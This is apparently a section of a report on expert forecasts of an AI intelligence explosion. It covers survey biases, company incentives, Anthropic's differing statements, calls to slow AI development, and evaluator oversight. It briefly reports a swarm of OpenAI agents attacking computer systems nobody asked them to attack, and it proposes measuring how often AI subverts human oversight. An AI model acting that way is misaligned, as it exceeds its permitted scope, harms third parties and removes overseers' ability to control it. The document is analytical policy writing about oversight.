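An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they mention two differences between the questions that may have contributed. Only the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also had to give dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first could easily make full automation seem further off.

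Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The survey asked some people for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach 50%, and others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. In 2023, answers to the first question put HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts combine the answers by fitting a curve to the few points each person supplies and then merging the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Such choices can greatly change the result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates many centuries away.

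A headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is accurate but selective, because the same survey also supports a date of 2116. A gap this large suggests that many respondents had no settled date and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind.

Of the jobs in the survey, AI researcher is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Respondents in 2023 predicted an earlier date for its automation than those in 2016 did, but later dates for surgeons, lorry drivers and shop assistants. Respondents skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

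### People who don't answer

When most of the people invited to a survey don't reply, the result can be badly wrong even if everyone who replies is honest. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect an intelligence explosion and 700 don't. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, 90 of the 160 replies, or 56%, come from people who expect an explosion, although only 30% of the researchers do. The response rate in this example is 16%, close to that of the AI Impacts surveys. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same 56%, with a narrower margin of error.

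Such a difference in response rates is possible, since the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey was more than six times as likely to reply as the Greek association. But AI Impacts did much more to prevent one. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid participants about 50 dollars each so that people without strong views would have a reason to take part.

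The group also looked for signs of bias. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. People with a first degree from Asia tended to expect HLMI earlier, so their lower response rate probably made the combined date slightly too late. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample.

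These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they can't rule one out, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. A 15% response rate is not unusual. AI Impacts compares it with the 4% rate of a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

The 7.6% figure is reassuring about who took part, but it also means that most of the people who answered questions about an intelligence explosion had thought little about the subject.

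### Interviews at companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked for people who had thought about the subject. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 (14%) in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. To get a range of views, they asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

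Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People who write papers on self-improving AI are likely to consider it important, so this result is not evidence that 80% of AI researchers agree. The participants' doubts are more informative because the group was chosen partly for its interest in the subject. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons for scepticism about explosive growth. Compute was the constraint that participants mentioned most often.

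Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

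Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. They also discuss the subject regularly at work, and their managers encourage it. Academics described a culture in which criticism earns respect, and one said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a split even if company researchers had no information that academics lacked.

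The interviews can't show which explanation is right. The sample was very small, with seven current company researchers, four former ones and nine academics, five of whom were doctoral students. Field identified the themes alone, and the AI model Claude classified each participant's position for the charts. The interviews took place a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

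The split isn't absolute either. Thirteen of the 22 people who signed the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues list a university affiliation. But they chose to sign it, so their names don't show how common their view is among academics.

Interviews are also a poor way to compare countries. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence explosion is years off, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. But in all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. The surveys are better evidence about researchers, but they cover many Asian countries and ask about HLMI rather than an intelligence explosion, so both could be right.

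### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the same panel of experts, known as LEAP, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 members as the kind of experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

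This frame defines experts as people whose opinions are likely to matter to governments, not necessarily people who are likely to be right. It also gives policy specialists a lot of weight. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

In 2025 the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies, who were predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. But the experts expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

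Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This result and the split between companies and universities in the interviews could both be right, because the two projects asked about different things. People can agree about electricity use and working hours in 2030 and still disagree about whether AI will take over AI research. "Industry" is also a broader category than the handful of companies in the interviews.

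The panel's most quoted result on rapid progress is Murphy and colleagues' report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to exaggerate it, would have answered 25%. The criticism is correct, so the 23% is not the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

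A wave of questions in late 2025 was meant to cover the feedback loop, but most were about things that might accompany one, such as companies' hiring and data centres. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers.

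They were also too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that a mathematical institute listed in 2000. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

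By the spring of 2026, the panel had become more impressed with AI. The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and, for the last row, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The level of importance is on a ten-point scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Forecast, April to June 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
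|---|---|---|---|
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task it does that reliably by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's importance by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions, a change from 2025 and from the 2022 tournament. Progress was also outpacing the forecasts of all three groups. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos could do tasks of three hours and six minutes with 80% reliability, longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

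The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so these figures imply a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland's group expects in 2027 is a narrower milestone, but an intelligence explosion starting then would probably bring AGI long before the 2050s. In May, six months before METR published its assessment, most of the panel evidently didn't expect one so soon.

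### What agreement among respondents is worth

These surveys show that AI researchers do not dismiss the intelligence explosion, but have no consensus in its favour. Even in 2016, half of the respondents gave the argument at least roughly even odds. For the LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues calculated that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

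A stronger majority would still be hard to interpret. Respondents read the same papers and use the same AI models, so their opinions are not independent. Many also know little about parts of the subject. An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have looked them up. Either way, as Karnofsky found, people who aren't worried haven't always examined the arguments and rejected them.

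Knowing the arguments about safety is also different from knowing whether AI research will accelerate. Few surveys ask directly about acceleration. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which people predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Unlike questions about dates, these questions can separate what someone expects AI to be able to do from what they think would follow. But only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, too few to show what either group thinks.

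## Inside knowledge, financial interest and independence

The people with the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research work for the companies doing that research. Those companies gain or lose depending on what investors, customers and governments believe about it. Outsiders who ignore these employees therefore lose the best evidence, but taking their word means trusting an interested party.

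A speaker's interest can make a statement weaker evidence without making it false. If a company would announce rapid progress whether or not any was happening, its announcement is no evidence of progress. How far to discount a statement depends on whether the speaker has an interest in overstating or understating the matter, and an AI company has reasons to do both.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

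AI companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Recursive Superintelligence raised more than 650 million dollars within months by promising what its name describes. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was talking of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company can defend such a figure more easily if investors believe its AI will soon improve itself than if they think it sells ordinary software.

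Companies' reasons to understate how much AI speeds up their progress get less attention. A company that has promised extra precautions once AI doubles its pace of progress would rather not find that this has happened. It may also fear regulation, or worry that competitors would learn what works from its figures.

Employees often own shares, so they have financial interests too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about AI, but not that his predicted dates are right. He now leads a group whose reputation depends on those dates.

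Safety organisations need donors and governments to take the risk seriously. METR relies on donations, and it would probably receive less if everyone decided that AI research was not accelerating. But it also needs cooperation from AI companies, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

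METR's record is hard to explain by a wish either to frighten people or to please Anthropic. Its best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report didn't give enough evidence to show this.

Some sceptics also have a financial or reputational interest in their position. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and investors have more reason to fund it if they think language models are approaching a dead end. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so an intelligence explosion would embarrass them. Karpf has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, so it would be awkward for him to decide that one of them was right.

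Nearly everyone who knows the subject has a stake in it, so comparing what the same people say to different audiences is more useful than trying to settle the question by believing those who have none.

### What Anthropic told different audiences

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the acceleration at least four times between August and November 2026.

| When | Audience | What they said |
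|---|---|---|
| August | Readers of the public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | METR, in the private version | Just under 2, more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but possibly above 2 |
| September | Readers of Amodei's essay | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors |
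| November | Prospective shareholders | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration |

The public sentence in August accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the doubt that METR saw in the private version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so a wish to stay below it could explain the wording. The company is unlikely to have been trying to impress investors, because a company about to sell shares would then have mentioned the higher figure. The wording may also be innocent, since people summarising an uncertain estimate often give the middle and drop the range. One sentence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to assume that companies always exaggerate.

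Anthropic's stock-market filing is harder to interpret. Companies that sell shares can face lawsuits if they leave out a serious risk, so their lawyers list every risk they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because the filing lists so many risks, this warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

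Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He also reads recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore has to tell investors that the feedback loop is both its plan and a hazard, and a reader can find support for either accusation in the filing.

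### Two readings of the calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian states.

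On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

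These calls can be read as statements against interest. Courts and historians give extra weight to an admission that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom invent them. Companies that sell AI would normally want people to think it is safe and to let them build it as fast as they can. Amodei has also not always called for a slowdown. In 2023 he rejected a pause, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reports that OpenAI decided in September to delay its stock-market listing, although companies postpone listings for many reasons.

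Karpf reads Amodei's call as self-serving. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race, that a slower race benefits the leader, and that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already does. Amodei himself wrote that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The warning also works as an advertisement, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to need an international agreement to contain it. Even his example of what can go wrong came from a competitor, although he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

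The limits that the speakers accept on their own are a better guide to their sincerity than the limits they propose for everyone. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These are real but fairly small sacrifices. If a new model arrived every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the time, and staff could use the previous model meanwhile. OpenAI gives up less for now under Altman and Brockman's proposal, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet and would bind competitors too.

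The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". That seems the most likely explanation of both the warnings and the share sale, so the calls are good evidence that Amodei believes AI research is accelerating. They are weaker evidence that he is right, since the programmers in METR's trial sincerely but wrongly believed AI had made them faster. Even if he is right, his company may be the wrong one to write the rules.

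### When ten opinions count as one

If one person's judgement may be biased, asking more people helps only if they could have noticed that person's mistake.

Opinions copied blindly from one person add nothing to that person's own, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. But the reader usually doesn't know whether people who agree have copied. Suppose that ten experts say a claim is true, that each is right 70% of the time about claims like this one, and that the reader gave the claim a 50% chance of being true before hearing them. Either all ten worked it out alone, or nine copied the tenth. The table shows what the reader should then believe.

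| Reader's initial confidence that the ten judged independently | Probability that the claim is true, once all ten say so |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 0% | 70% |

Even someone who was 90% sure that the ten experts were independent would be only 76% confident that a claim they all endorsed was true. Ten independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would all correctly call a true claim true only about 3% of the time, whereas ten people who share one opinion always agree. Complete agreement on a hard question is therefore a sign that the experts share a source.

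Estimates of a number have the same problem. If the errors in *n* equally good estimates have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is only as accurate as this many independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth just under two.

Karpf describes AI safety as "a very small world", and the reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example. In her article about the assessment, Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had also used, for help with the modelling. She also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, who four days later moved their own dates forward. All of them are open about this, and asking knowledgeable friends for comments is good practice, but their views are not independent evidence of the acceleration.

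Ten organisations that depend on one donor may agree without anyone asking them to. The donor may have chosen them because it found their views convincing, and organisations that lost its confidence may have closed.

But people also agree when the evidence is good. Astronomers all give the same date for an eclipse, and nobody takes that as a sign of a clique. In the calculation above, experts who were right 99% of the time would all agree about 90% of the time, so their agreement would not be suspicious. People who study the same question also get to know one another, so their friendships may result from their work rather than cause their opinions.

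METR's assessment offers some support for this reply. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who merely repeated what their friends already thought would not have reached a conclusion that surprised them all. Mowshowitz adds that company insiders had been saying publicly for some time that things were speeding up, and he was puzzled that anyone needed METR to confirm it.

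Still, they converged mostly on one assessment of one company, with much of the evidence redacted. Ten careful readers can find a flaw in METR's reasoning or suggest another explanation for its graph, but they can't check figures that none of them has seen. It would be much more informative if someone using data from another company got the same answer.

### Remedies

People have proposed or tried several ways to make interested testimony more trustworthy. They deal with different problems.

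| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Someone from outside the company sees its private evidence | The public must trust the outsider, and the company may be able to end the access |
| Disclosure of funding | Readers learn of an interest | Nobody knows how much it affected the conclusion |
| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents have to find out exactly where they disagree | Private evidence stays private |
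| Public bets | Forecasters pay for being vague or overconfident | The stakes are small, and some claims are hard to settle |
| Required reporting | Companies can't choose what to reveal or when | They can still interpret the definitions to suit themselves |

The value of outside access depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal version of the August risk report when they wrote another review of it, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the assessment of acceleration, Anthropic gave METR far more data and redacted far more. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. That right is valuable because without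 it readers could not tell whether a case was weak or only looked weak because evidence had been redacted.

An evaluator that works with several companies is also less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

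Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have a government behind them. He thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay them, since an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees for similar work will eventually apply for a job at the company. A law requiring embedded evaluators, with a regulator paying them from a charge on the companies, would meet most of these objections. Amodei's second essay does ask for embedded evaluators to be required by law.

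Voluntary arrangements also depend on someone choosing to use them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz went through the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Disclosure takes little effort, and METR did it well when it reported a staff member's job offer from Anthropic. But disclosure helps less in a field where almost everyone has something to disclose.

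In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study or write a paper together, as Kahneman and Klein did. They don't always end up agreeing. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. Afterwards the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Such an exercise is still useful for the debate about an intelligence explosion if it identifies a disagreement that can be tested, such as how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

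Bets make people state their claims precisely. In 2002, Kurzweil made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with 20,000 dollars at stake. Someone who bets that the world will end couldn't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars in advance. Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030. Bets of this size test how clearly people think, but they can't outweigh the interests of a company that has raised 141 billion dollars.

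Required reporting would reduce selective disclosure the most, because a company would have to publish the same figures whether or not they suited it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests several measures, including how a company divides its compute, what share of its research spending goes on capital rather than staff, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it subverts human oversight. If the law had required the compute figures, Anthropic could not have dropped METR's check of them.

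They accept that much of this is commercially sensitive, and recommend that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Publishing only totals would protect secrets but could hide the most important event, a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five companies doubled its pace and the other four didn't change, the average would rise by only 20%. A government would need each company's own figures to notice. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could get information more quickly by subpoenaing Anthropic and reading what METR was not allowed to publish. Mowshowitz supports the idea.
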